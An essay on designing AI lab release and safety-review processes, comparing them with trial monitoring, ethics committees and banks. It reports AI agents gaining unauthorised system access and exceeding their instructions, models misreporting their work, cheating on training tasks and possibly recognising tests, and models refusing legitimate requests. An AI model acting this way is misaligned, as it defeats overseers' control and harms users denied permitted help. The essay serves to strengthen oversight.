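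A fast first response makes it easier to raise an alarm, because a worker who gets help within seconds has little reason to wait until she is certain. Few questions about an AI model can be answered that quickly, but someone could confirm within a day that a test was skipped or a monitor is broken, even if deciding what to do about it took much longer. The NRC's old procedure put every objection through a lengthy review.

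A criterion fixed in advance protects the person who applies it. A monitoring committee that stops a trial after 37 deaths in one group and 13 in the other doesn't have to justify its courage or loyalty. In the Starliner meetings, by contrast, the two sides had to argue about how much risk was acceptable while the astronauts waited in orbit. A criterion can also settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Toyota stops its line in that case, whereas the shuttle managers carried on. In August 2026, OpenAI's Critical threshold worked more like Toyota's rule, because being unable to rule out the danger was enough to trigger a pause.

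### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The harms that labs fear most are rare and may never have happened before. The monitoring committee in the example waits for 50 deaths before its first look, but nobody would accept a rule that waited for several AI disasters. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If a lab has made 20 releases without a catastrophe, the risk of one at each release could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Labs can instead count smaller failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but nobody knows how well these predict a catastrophe. NASA had years of damaged O-rings to learn from, yet it came to see each safe return as reassurance.

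Labs also lack an agreed measure of failure. A death means the same thing in any trial, and a Toyota worker can compare a bolt with a standard, but the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off in April 2025 had nothing to compare it with. Even precise results can be ambiguous, because a model that misbehaves less in tests may have improved or may have recognised the tests. A lab can still write down beforehand which result would stop a launch, but it can't know its rule's error rate as a trial statistician does, and a threshold set for last year's dangers may not cover new ones.

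Finally, when one company stops, a rival may continue. When Toyota stops a line, no other carmaker puts the faulty car on the road. A drug company that ends a trial has competitors, but they answer to the same regulators. Banks are the closest comparison, because when one bank's risk officer forbids a profitable product, other banks may sell it for years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had better share returns in the crisis but no better returns in other years, so shareholders didn't visibly reward their caution until the losses came. Those banks did at least have fewer bad loans. But if a lab holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the lab's caution protects neither the lab nor the public.

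## When does review cost more than it saves?

Delaying a model has downsides even if no rival takes advantage of the delay. Customers wait, staff can't move on to other work, and any good the model would do comes later. More review is worth the delay only if it has a reasonable chance of improving the decision.

Suppose a model has passed the usual tests but still has a 1% chance of hiding a serious danger, and releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as 1,000 weeks of delay. If a new week-long test has a 30% chance of catching the danger, it would prevent as much harm on average as three weeks of delay would cause (1% × 30% × 1,000), so the lab should run it. Repeating the old tests for a week might have only a 5% chance of catching the danger, which would prevent as much harm as half a week of delay would cause, so the lab should launch instead. But if releasing a dangerous model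 would do ten times as much harm, even repeating the old tests would be worthwhile. A long review can therefore be worthwhile, particularly if it is still producing new evidence.

### How to recognise paralysis

Paralysis means that review delays work without improving the decision. A lab can't observe this directly, but it can look for four signs in its records.

| Sign | What a lab could count | Innocent explanation |
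|---|---|---|
| Long waits without new evidence | Days since the last new test result | A slow experiment is still running |
| Repeated reviews of the same question | Settled questions that someone reopened | The model or its safeguards have changed |
| Objections nobody can resolve | Objections for which nobody can name a test or change that would settle them | No good test exists yet |
| Staff avoiding review | Projects that skipped review, or that staff split up to stay below a threshold | The rule covers harmless work |

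OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such counts, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and on what the labs choose to disclose.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), one of the more detailed disclosures, describes a review process that fell behind. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each one. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as tasks that models could cheat on, and it reinstated them only after they were fixed.

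A month is a long stop, but this one uncovered new problems and then ended, so it doesn't look like paralysis. The backlog before it was more worrying. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. It doesn't attribute these dismissals to the backlog, but dismissing a warning is the quickest way to clear it, so an overloaded review process may both delay work and miss problems.

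### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that could rival ChatGPT, but had offered it to only a small number of people. Chatbots' false and biased statements had made companies cautious, according to *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a January 2023 New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald. BGR reported that Google didn't want to risk its reputation on an unfinished product that made things up.

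After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". A review council of senior executives met within two weeks to discuss the company's AI plans, and Google prepared to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. It also set up a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes a passage from the Times saying that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted and give teams developing AI ways to conduct their own reviews. Google still gave priority to accuracy and safety for a planned chatbot in its search engine. For some other products, it aimed to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them.

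Employees can also want faster review. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that some Meta employees shared internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI.

Google's caution spared it some embarrassment and gave it time to improve LaMDA, but it let OpenAI introduce the public to chatbots. Google had good reason to fear for its reputation. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Nobody has shown that the faster reviews caused the error.

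The reports don't show whether Google's reviewers were still learning anything about LaMDA in late 2022 or were just waiting. The speed of the reversal suggests that Google had no fixed standard for when a chatbot was ready. ChatGPT's success did provide some evidence, since it showed that many people would accept a chatbot that made mistakes. But it didn't make Google's own products any safer, and its main effect was that Google had more to lose by waiting.

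Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By delaying its model's release, Anthropic gained time for research and may have postponed a race between AI companies by a few months, until ChatGPT started one anyway. But Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, and users waited longer for a useful product. The company had a clear reason to wait and released the model when that reason weakened, so the delay wasn't paralysis. However, most of the benefit depended on what competitors did, so Anthropic couldn't secure it by waiting.

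### The split of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about whether to slow down. OpenAI announced that it had paused some training and was delaying Astra. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

The same report gave reasons to doubt that the safeguards were enough. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in models' abilities (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats by contractors over eleven months,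 as The Next Web reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed less than it seemed. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had also stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of unreleased models until it had better precautions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, so parts of Anthropic's training stopped for longer, although Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause. The companies differed partly in how much they stopped and partly in how soon they told the public.

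Both labs had commercial reasons to keep any pause short. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers might switch to a better model. A safety framework quoted by Axios contains a more principled argument against pausing alone, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. This argument is serious, but any lab can use it at any time, whether or not its rivals are about to overtake it.

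Customers had also complained about safeguards. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models often refused legitimate requests, and around the start of September the company released versions designed to interfere less. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and some users would see about 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so they had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were being careful.

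Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, but another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Competition for staff may even have favoured a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had several others who had worked on safety or ethics.

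These reactions show that competition can push a lab in either direction, but they don't show how strongly. No public figures exist on how many customers either company lost by pausing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A shared rule would also weaken the argument against pausing alone, because a lab that paused would know its rivals had to meet the same standard.

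### Research ethics committees

Researchers have asked a dozen independent panels to review the same medical study, but nobody has done this with an AI model. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, usually has to approve a study on people before it can begin.

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes sending an identical proposal to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know about the experiment. The trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. It would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the proposal, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two committees picked at random from the 12 would have disagreed 41% of the time.

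Committees disagree even more about what is wrong with a proposal. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed 15 committees' reviews of the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine committees gave provisional approval and six rejected it. Between them they raised 130 different themes, but only eight came up in more than half the reviews. The committees may have been harsher because they couldn't question the researchers, as they normally would.

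If AI reviewers were this inconsistent, a lab's launch could depend on which of them was on duty, and even more so if each had a veto.

The delays vary just as much. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a single study of brain injuries through 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The median wait for approval was 114 days, and the longest was 535. No committee rejected the study. The median wait was 98 days where one central approval covered a whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals then had to review the entire proposal again. These countries may differ in other ways, but this gap is the clearest sign in these studies that reviewing the same question repeatedly wastes time.

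Some of the delay in review occurs before a committee receives the application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found that researchers at 14 US sites took 45 days on average to submit their applications, while the boards took 14 days to approve them. The researchers may have been slow partly because the rules were unclear. A lab that timed only its reviewers would miss this kind of delay.

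Some critics argue that such delays kill people. Whitney and Schneider tried to estimate how many, using a large international trial of drugs that prevent blood clots. The basic idea is that if a new treatment would save 100 lives a month and review delays it by two months, the review causes 200 deaths. But this is true only if patients would otherwise have received the treatment two months sooner. If the researchers were still hiring staff while they waited for approval, the review may have caused no deaths. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* describes Whitney and Schneider's article as fairly balanced, but notes that other critics have used it to make far more sweeping claims.

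Pearce's *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) goes further and claims that caution kills thousands of people for every life it saves. Much of his evidence, such as a 1973 study of a US law that required companies to prove their drugs worked, is about drug regulators, so it can't show how much harm ethics committees do. When a critic objected that he had no data on delays from ethics review, Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026) cited a faster system that cut the average review from 63 days to 18.8. That shows committees can work much faster, but not how many patients the slower system harmed.

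There is little evidence on how much harm ethics review boards prevent. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards had not assessed how well the boards protect people. The agencies have since consulted experts but have not adopted a new way to measure this. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure them.

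Boards may also spend their effort on the wrong problems. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews at large US medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But in 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they didn't discuss how to reduce that risk. A safety team could similarly spend weeks on the wording of a system card because wording is easier to correct than a model.

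Ethics review may still be useful despite the missing evidence. Researchers may drop dangerous ideas because they know a committee would reject them, and no study of submitted proposals would detect this. Injuries that never happened are also much harder to count than days of delay, which can make review look worse than it is.

### Why false stops are harder to see

For a single decision, the bias is usually toward blocking the release. Releasing a dangerous model may lead to victims, lawsuits and an investigation that traces the harm back to whoever approved the launch, whereas the people a blocked model would have helped don't know who they are. Pearce cites an argument by Eichler and colleagues that drug regulators are biased in this way because the public sees the harm from a bad drug but not from the absence of a good one.

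This bias is probably weaker in an AI lab, because executives notice the revenue they lose when a launch is delayed. But they notice it whether or not the delay was justified, and lost revenue doesn't measure everything the public loses.

Defensive security tools are a good example. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in, but it can also help the software's owners fix the flaws first. Suppose attackers will have a model this capable in six months. If a lab takes two months to decide whether to share its own model with defenders, the defenders lose a third of their head start. Nobody could later identify the break-ins that the extra time would have prevented.

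Neither withholding a model from everyone nor releasing it to everyone at once is automatically safe. Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it first to selected defenders. In August OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders even as it held Astra back, according to Pondero AI's *OpenAI paused Astra training. Anthropic raised its misalignment alarm* (2026).

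A lab can measure false stops more easily for single requests than for whole models. It can check a sample of the requests its safeguards blocked and count how many were harmless. It can't do this for a model it never released, but it can record what it hoped to learn from each delay and whether it learned it. If ten delays in a row uncovered nothing and changed nothing, the lab would have a reason to shorten the next one, but not to skip it, since it might uncover something serious.

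### Remedies and how people could abuse them

There are several ways to speed up review, but each can be exploited both by people who want to launch regardless of the consequences and by people who want to stop a launch without justifying it.

| Remedy | Abuse by someone eager to launch | Abuse by someone eager to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Review scaled to risk | Describe a major model as a minor update | Call every model high-risk |
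| Deadline for reviewers | Withhold evidence until time runs out | Keep asking questions that stop the clock |
| Hold that lapses | Wait for it to end without answering the objection | File the same objection again in new words |
| Staged release | Widen access without another review | Never allow the second stage |
| One named decision-maker | Appoint someone compliant | Blame that person only for misses, so that stopping always feels safer |

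Scaling review to risk saves the most time when most projects are harmless. England's ethics committees have a shorter "proportionate review" for less contentious studies. But someone has to sort the projects, and reviewers can disagree about that too. In the study by Patel and colleagues, 12 US boards reviewed a project through a faster procedure, while two took the same project to a full meeting. A fast track can also weaken review if teams that want to launch conduct their own checks, as the Green Lane shows. A lab could reduce this risk by having someone outside the product team choose the level of review.

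Deadlines help when reviewers are slow because nothing forces them to finish, but reviewers can also be slow because they have too much work. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, examined 807 trials at five University of California campuses and identified heavy workloads as one influence on approval times. In that case, a deadline without more staff could just make reviews shallower.

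If a launch may go ahead once the review deadline passes, a product team benefits from sending bad results late. For example, if reviewers have 14 days and the team delivers a worrying test result on day 13, the reviewers have only one day to study it. The UK's method of timing ethics reviews removes this incentive by stopping the clock while researchers answer reviewers' questions. But the official time then understates how long the researchers waited, and reviewers can prolong the process by asking unnecessary questions. A lab could limit these problems by having reviewers send most of their questions at once and by publishing both the official time and the total time.

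A hold that lapses puts the burden on whoever wants to keep it, so a forgotten objection can't block a launch. But the hold can lapse on day 15 while the danger is still real. Anthropic tied a different kind of stop to results instead of a date. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Criteria like these work when staff know how to fix the problem, but a vague concern might never be settled, so an expiry date suits it better.

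Staged release reduces the harm from delaying a safe model, because some people benefit early, and the harm from releasing a dangerous one, because it reaches fewer users. It works less well if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour inside the lab, or if the lab publishes the weights. A long first stage can also keep a safe model from most people without anyone noticing, since the lab can say it has released the model.

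Naming one decision-maker prevents deadlock and repeated reviews. The US has tried something similar by requiring many federally funded multisite studies to use a single ethics board, with disappointing results. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* describes persistent problems more than four years after the first of these rules took effect, and Pearce quotes a finding that the change often "shifted or even increased burden". Hospitals still had to work out who was responsible for what, and some repeated parts of the review locally.

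A single reviewer can also become too eager to please. Experts told GAO that for-profit ethics boards might approve studies quickly to satisfy the companies that pay them. OpenAI and Anthropic already give the final decision to one or two executives who can end a deadlock, so naming a decision-maker there wouldn't save much time. Those executives can cut short useful reviews as well as pointless ones.

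## What would a process built on this evidence look like?

A lab that wants to catch dangers without getting stuck in review has to give its safety team, directors, staff and outsiders roles in a single procedure. Researchers have published several designs, which differ most in who could stop a deployment.

### Three lines of defence

Many listed companies divide risk management among three groups, known as lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same. Researchers and product managers would be responsible for the risks of what they build. A risk function, usually under a chief risk officer, would advise them and challenge their work. Internal audit, a team of employees independent of management, would check how well everyone else manages risk and report directly to the board.

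*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how a head of audit would help the board judge how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of the risks. Auditors could check whether the lab skipped tests for some dangerous abilities, sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results, and find out whether the lab is keeping the promises in its safety framework. Whistleblowers could also go to the auditors, because showing them confidential material would be safer than showing it to an outsider.

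The main weakness of this design is that the risk function may see only what the product teams choose to show it. Dividing responsibility can also leave everyone assuming that someone else has it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents said their organisations used this design, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units, though the perceived fall may not be real.

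Internal audit also takes time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. Managers can win auditors over, and few people know both auditing and AI. In other industries, auditors have a reputation for stepping in too late. For these reasons, auditors are better suited to checking a lab's release process every year than to judging a single launch.

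OpenAI and Anthropic may strengthen their internal audit anyway as they prepare to go public. But a team that checked only the accounts would not improve release decisions. Large technology companies already have auditors, who, according to Schuett, often neglect the risks that AI poses to society.

### A board for internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed two bodies to control how a lab uses a model internally before release. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would test the model before other staff could use it, set technical limits on its use and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide which staff, if any, could use the model and for what. The board could consist of outside experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials. It could also demand more tests and audit who had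 access.

Staff could not use a model without the overseeing board's consent. OpenAI's directors can delay or reverse a launch, but they don't have to approve it first. The company could still disband the overseeing board or overrule it, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote about OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The board would also base its decision on a report by the lab's own employees. One of its suggested tasks, reviewing internal use every day, would be too much for outside experts with other jobs unless software did most of the checking.

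### A supervisor who can stop the work

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes placing an outside supervisor in each lab, paid from a fund that all the labs contribute to. The supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment.

The lab would also record who made each important decision, even one as small as classing an incident as minor. Before each decision, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch would challenge it in writing, and the record would show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Finally, the lab would publish how long it took to build each model, how long an independent team took to check it, and what that team must finish before the lab takes its next step.

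The supervisor's power would depend on a contract, which a lab has little reason to sign if its rivals don't. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask labs to begin by publishing who holds which powers. They also warn that a lab could make the scheme a formality, for example by recording challenges after the decision or by writing the list of actions so that it never applies. Even a supervisor with real power may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

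### One release, day by day

The illustrative timetable below combines parts of these proposals with practices that have worked in other industries. No lab uses it, and other lengths of time might work better.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lab fixes its tests and the results that would stop the launch |
| 14 | All reviewers receive the same results |
| 17 | Each reviewer submits a written judgement, before any discussion |
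| 19 | A named executive decides, and the head of safety can impose a 10-day hold |
| 29 | The hold lapses unless the board committee renews it |
| 90 | The lab compares the reviewers' predictions with what happened |

Suppose a lab wants to replace its customers' coding agent with a more capable one. On Day 0 it writes down that the new model must not misreport its work more often than the old one. It also decides that if the result is unclear, it will run more tests before launching. The embedded assessor comments on these criteria before anyone has seen a result, and prepares her own test.

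On Day 12 the engineer from the earlier example reports a fault in the monitor for hacking requests, and someone from another team confirms it the next day. The lab adds the fault to the results that every reviewer receives on Day 14.

In those results, the old model gave a false account of its work in 20 of 1,000 simulated tasks, and the new one did so in 31. The increase is worrying but inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten if the two models were equally honest.

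Everyone receives the full results because groups make poor use of information that only one member has. By Day 17, each reviewer writes down whether they would launch, what evidence would change their mind, and how likely certain problems are in the first 90 days. They do this before discussing the launch so that nobody can adjust their view to match the chief executive's. They then have two days to argue and negotiate conditions, such as repairing the monitor before launch.

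On Day 19 the executive decides to launch with a repaired monitor. The head of safety still thinks the new model may be less honest, so she imposes a hold and says she will use it to test both models on another 10,000 tasks each. If the new model again misreports its work about one and a half times as often as the old one, chance will be an implausible explanation, because it would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times. If the gap disappears, the launch goes ahead at most ten days late.

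If the gap remains, the executive can send the model back for more training or argue that customers would still be better off with it. If he wants to launch, the board committee must decide by Day 29 whether to renew the hold, and any renewal must state what would end the hold. If the committee lets the hold lapse, the executive may launch, but this is an override, so he must sign a written answer to the objection. The lab sends copies of the answer to the committee and the embedded assessor.

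### Why a hold and not a veto?

A hold allows the head of safety to act on weaker evidence than a veto would. In the earlier example, where a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false stop, a reviewer should block a release if the chance of danger is above about 1%. Suppose a 10-day hold does a fifth as much harm as a false stop, and testing during the hold would expose half of the real dangers. A hold is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.4%.

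The hold also lapses by default, so the head of safety can't block a model indefinitely by refusing to discuss it. To prevent her from imposing one hold after another, the lab could allow only one per release unless new evidence appears. Serious problems will often take longer than ten days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after the alarm about its hacking ability. A hold imposed on the day of the alarm would have needed two renewals to last until the launch, so the committee would have examined the case twice.

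If the tests would have taken two weeks anyway, the process adds five days to a launch. If the head of safety also imposes a full hold on one in ten acceptable releases, the average delay across all acceptable releases is six days. That seems reasonable for a major model but too long for a small update, which would need a shorter process.

Two weeks is too short for an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, so the embedded assessor would need access from early in training.

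### What can the lab learn by Day 90?

The Day 90 comparison should gradually show whose warnings deserve attention, but it will be slow for rare disasters. Suppose a lab makes 12 launches a year and a reviewer gives each a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. If she is right, the chance of a year without one is 54%. If her colleague's estimate of 1% is right instead, the chance is 89%. A year without a serious incident is therefore only weak evidence for his estimate over hers.

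Reviewers should also predict things that happen often, such as how many harmless requests the safeguards will block, or how soon outsiders will find a way around the model's refusals. By checking these predictions against what happens, the lab can tell within a few launches who understands the model, though someone who predicts small problems well may still be wrong about a catastrophe.

The lab should judge each decision by what people knew at the time. If it rewarded reviewers only for good outcomes, they would learn to object to everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a surgeon who does something similar, keeping his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who answered every warning carefully before a launch that went badly may just have been unlucky, but one who ignored a warning should have to explain why, even if nothing went wrong.

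### Who gets which power?

| Voice | What it contributes | When | Power | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Test results and a judgement of the danger | Days 0 to 19 | A 10-day hold, through its head | It knows the model best, but its false alarms should delay a launch only briefly |
| Board committee | A decision from people who don't have to deliver the launch | When a hold is about to lapse or an override arrives | Renewal of holds, in effect a veto over releases on hold | It has authority over executives, but no time to study every model |
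| Staff | Facts missing from the reports, such as a broken monitor | At any time | Advice, with a quick check and an answer | One person may know something vital, but many signatures add little evidence |
| Ethics council | Likely effects on users | Before the lab announces a product, and by Day 17 | Advice, which the lab publishes | Its members know about people more than models, and publicity makes them harder to ignore |
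| Embedded assessor | A separate test and a check on the lab's evidence | From training until Day 90 | Advice, with a direct line to the committee | She can find what a shared test misses, but assessors have no agreed standards yet |

Only the committee can stop a release for longer than ten days, and only once the head of safety has imposed a hold. It doesn't have a veto over every launch because directors who had to approve a model every month would probably start doing so without reading the material. The drawback is that if the head of safety never imposes a hold, the committee has no hold to renew. The assessor's direct line to the committee partly makes up for this, because the committee can take her warning to the full board, which can still reverse a decision.

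The ethics council might also benefit from direct access to the directors. Schuett and colleagues argue that such a council reduces risk more easily if it can speak to the board's risk committee, though it usually can't force the directors to act.

The embedded assessor has the best claim to more power because her evidence is the least likely to have the same gaps as the lab's. But if she could impose a hold, the lab would have a reason to choose a lenient assessor or limit what she sees. Giving her that power would make more sense once someone other than the lab chooses and pays her, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their supervisor.

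### Would it have changed past decisions?

Under this process, testers who felt something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have said so in writing before the release, and an executive would have had to answer them. The head of safety could also have put the release on hold. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the Day 0 criteria would not have covered it. Ten extra days would have helped only if someone had thought to look for it. OpenAI might also have considered the update too small for the full process.

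Under this process, the directors would have received the council's unanimous objection to adult mode and OpenAI's signed reply in January 2026, and the public would not have had to learn about the dispute from a newspaper. If OpenAI had set an error limit for its age checks on Day 0, misclassifying 12% of minors as adults could have justified a hold. But the council still could not have stopped the feature, and no timetable would have kept Sam Altman from announcing it on X before anyone had reviewed it.

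OpenAI would probably have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under this process too, but there would be a record of who made the decision, what scores the model needed and whether anyone wanted to launch it. The record would also have made clear whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) reported a delay, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the launch altogether.

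### How could people defeat it?

**Executives may control the evidence.** They could leave an embarrassing test out of the plan on Day 0, or send reviewers a summary instead of the full results, so that everyone receives the same misleading information on Day 14. An embedded assessor who chooses her own tests and reads the original records makes this harder, especially if management can't edit what she sends to the committee. Internal auditors could later examine a sample of launches and look for results that staff had produced but not passed on. The first safeguard fails if the lab withdraws the assessor's access, and the second fails if it appoints timid auditors. Determined executives could probably deceive their reviewers about one launch, but doing so for years would be harder.

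A chief executive who can't cancel a hold may dismiss the head of safety who imposed it. The lab could require the committee's consent to the dismissal and keep the hold in force until the committee decides. It should also name someone who can impose holds when the post is empty, as the chief risk officer's post was for months at Silicon Valley Bank.

These rules would not stop a chief executive from appointing a head of safety who never objects, or from cutting the safety team's budget until its head resigns. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep whoever holds the power to stop work outside the chief executive's chain of command. That offers more protection, but that person might hear less from the staff who build the models. They also suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. If no decisions had changed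 in two years, the committee should ask whether the head of safety was really challenging anyone.

**The lab may weaken its criteria.** The criteria have been in writing since Day 0, so the lab can't easily move the threshold after seeing the results, but it can choose an easier one for the next model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs set the scope of their own safety policies. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, two months after the paper argued that no institution could force a lab to delay or withdraw one. But the government has not published criteria that would keep a lab from weakening its own.

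A lab could require the committee's approval for any criterion weaker than the one it replaces, and publish the reason. It shouldn't ban such changes, because tests go out of date, as some of Anthropic's did in 2026. The committee would need the assessor's advice on whether a change fixed a bad test or just made the test easier to pass.

**Internal deployment may begin before Day 0.** This is the most serious problem, because staff and automated agents may already have used a model for months. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before any release decision. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Beaumont reported that in September, a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced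 models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. A release process would have started too late to prevent any of this.

The lab therefore needs a similar but much faster process before internal use. If staff had to wait 19 days for each new version, research would nearly stop, and they would be tempted to work around the rule. OpenAI's alignment tests, which a model must pass before staff can use it, and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview are closer to what is needed. The head of safety could have the same power to impose a hold at this stage, and the team that Stix and colleagues propose could set the limits on early use.

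A day of tests can't establish much, so the lab has to rely mostly on monitoring after release. Someone also has to be responsible for following up on what the monitoring finds, or a warning in May could again go unaddressed until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each running agent a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. Unlike a hold, which someone has to impose, the expiry date stops the agent unless someone decides it should continue.

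Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a lab followed these rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how labs decide on internal deployment than on releases. Customers may notice when a released model misbehaves, but only the lab and its embedded assessors can see what an internal model does.
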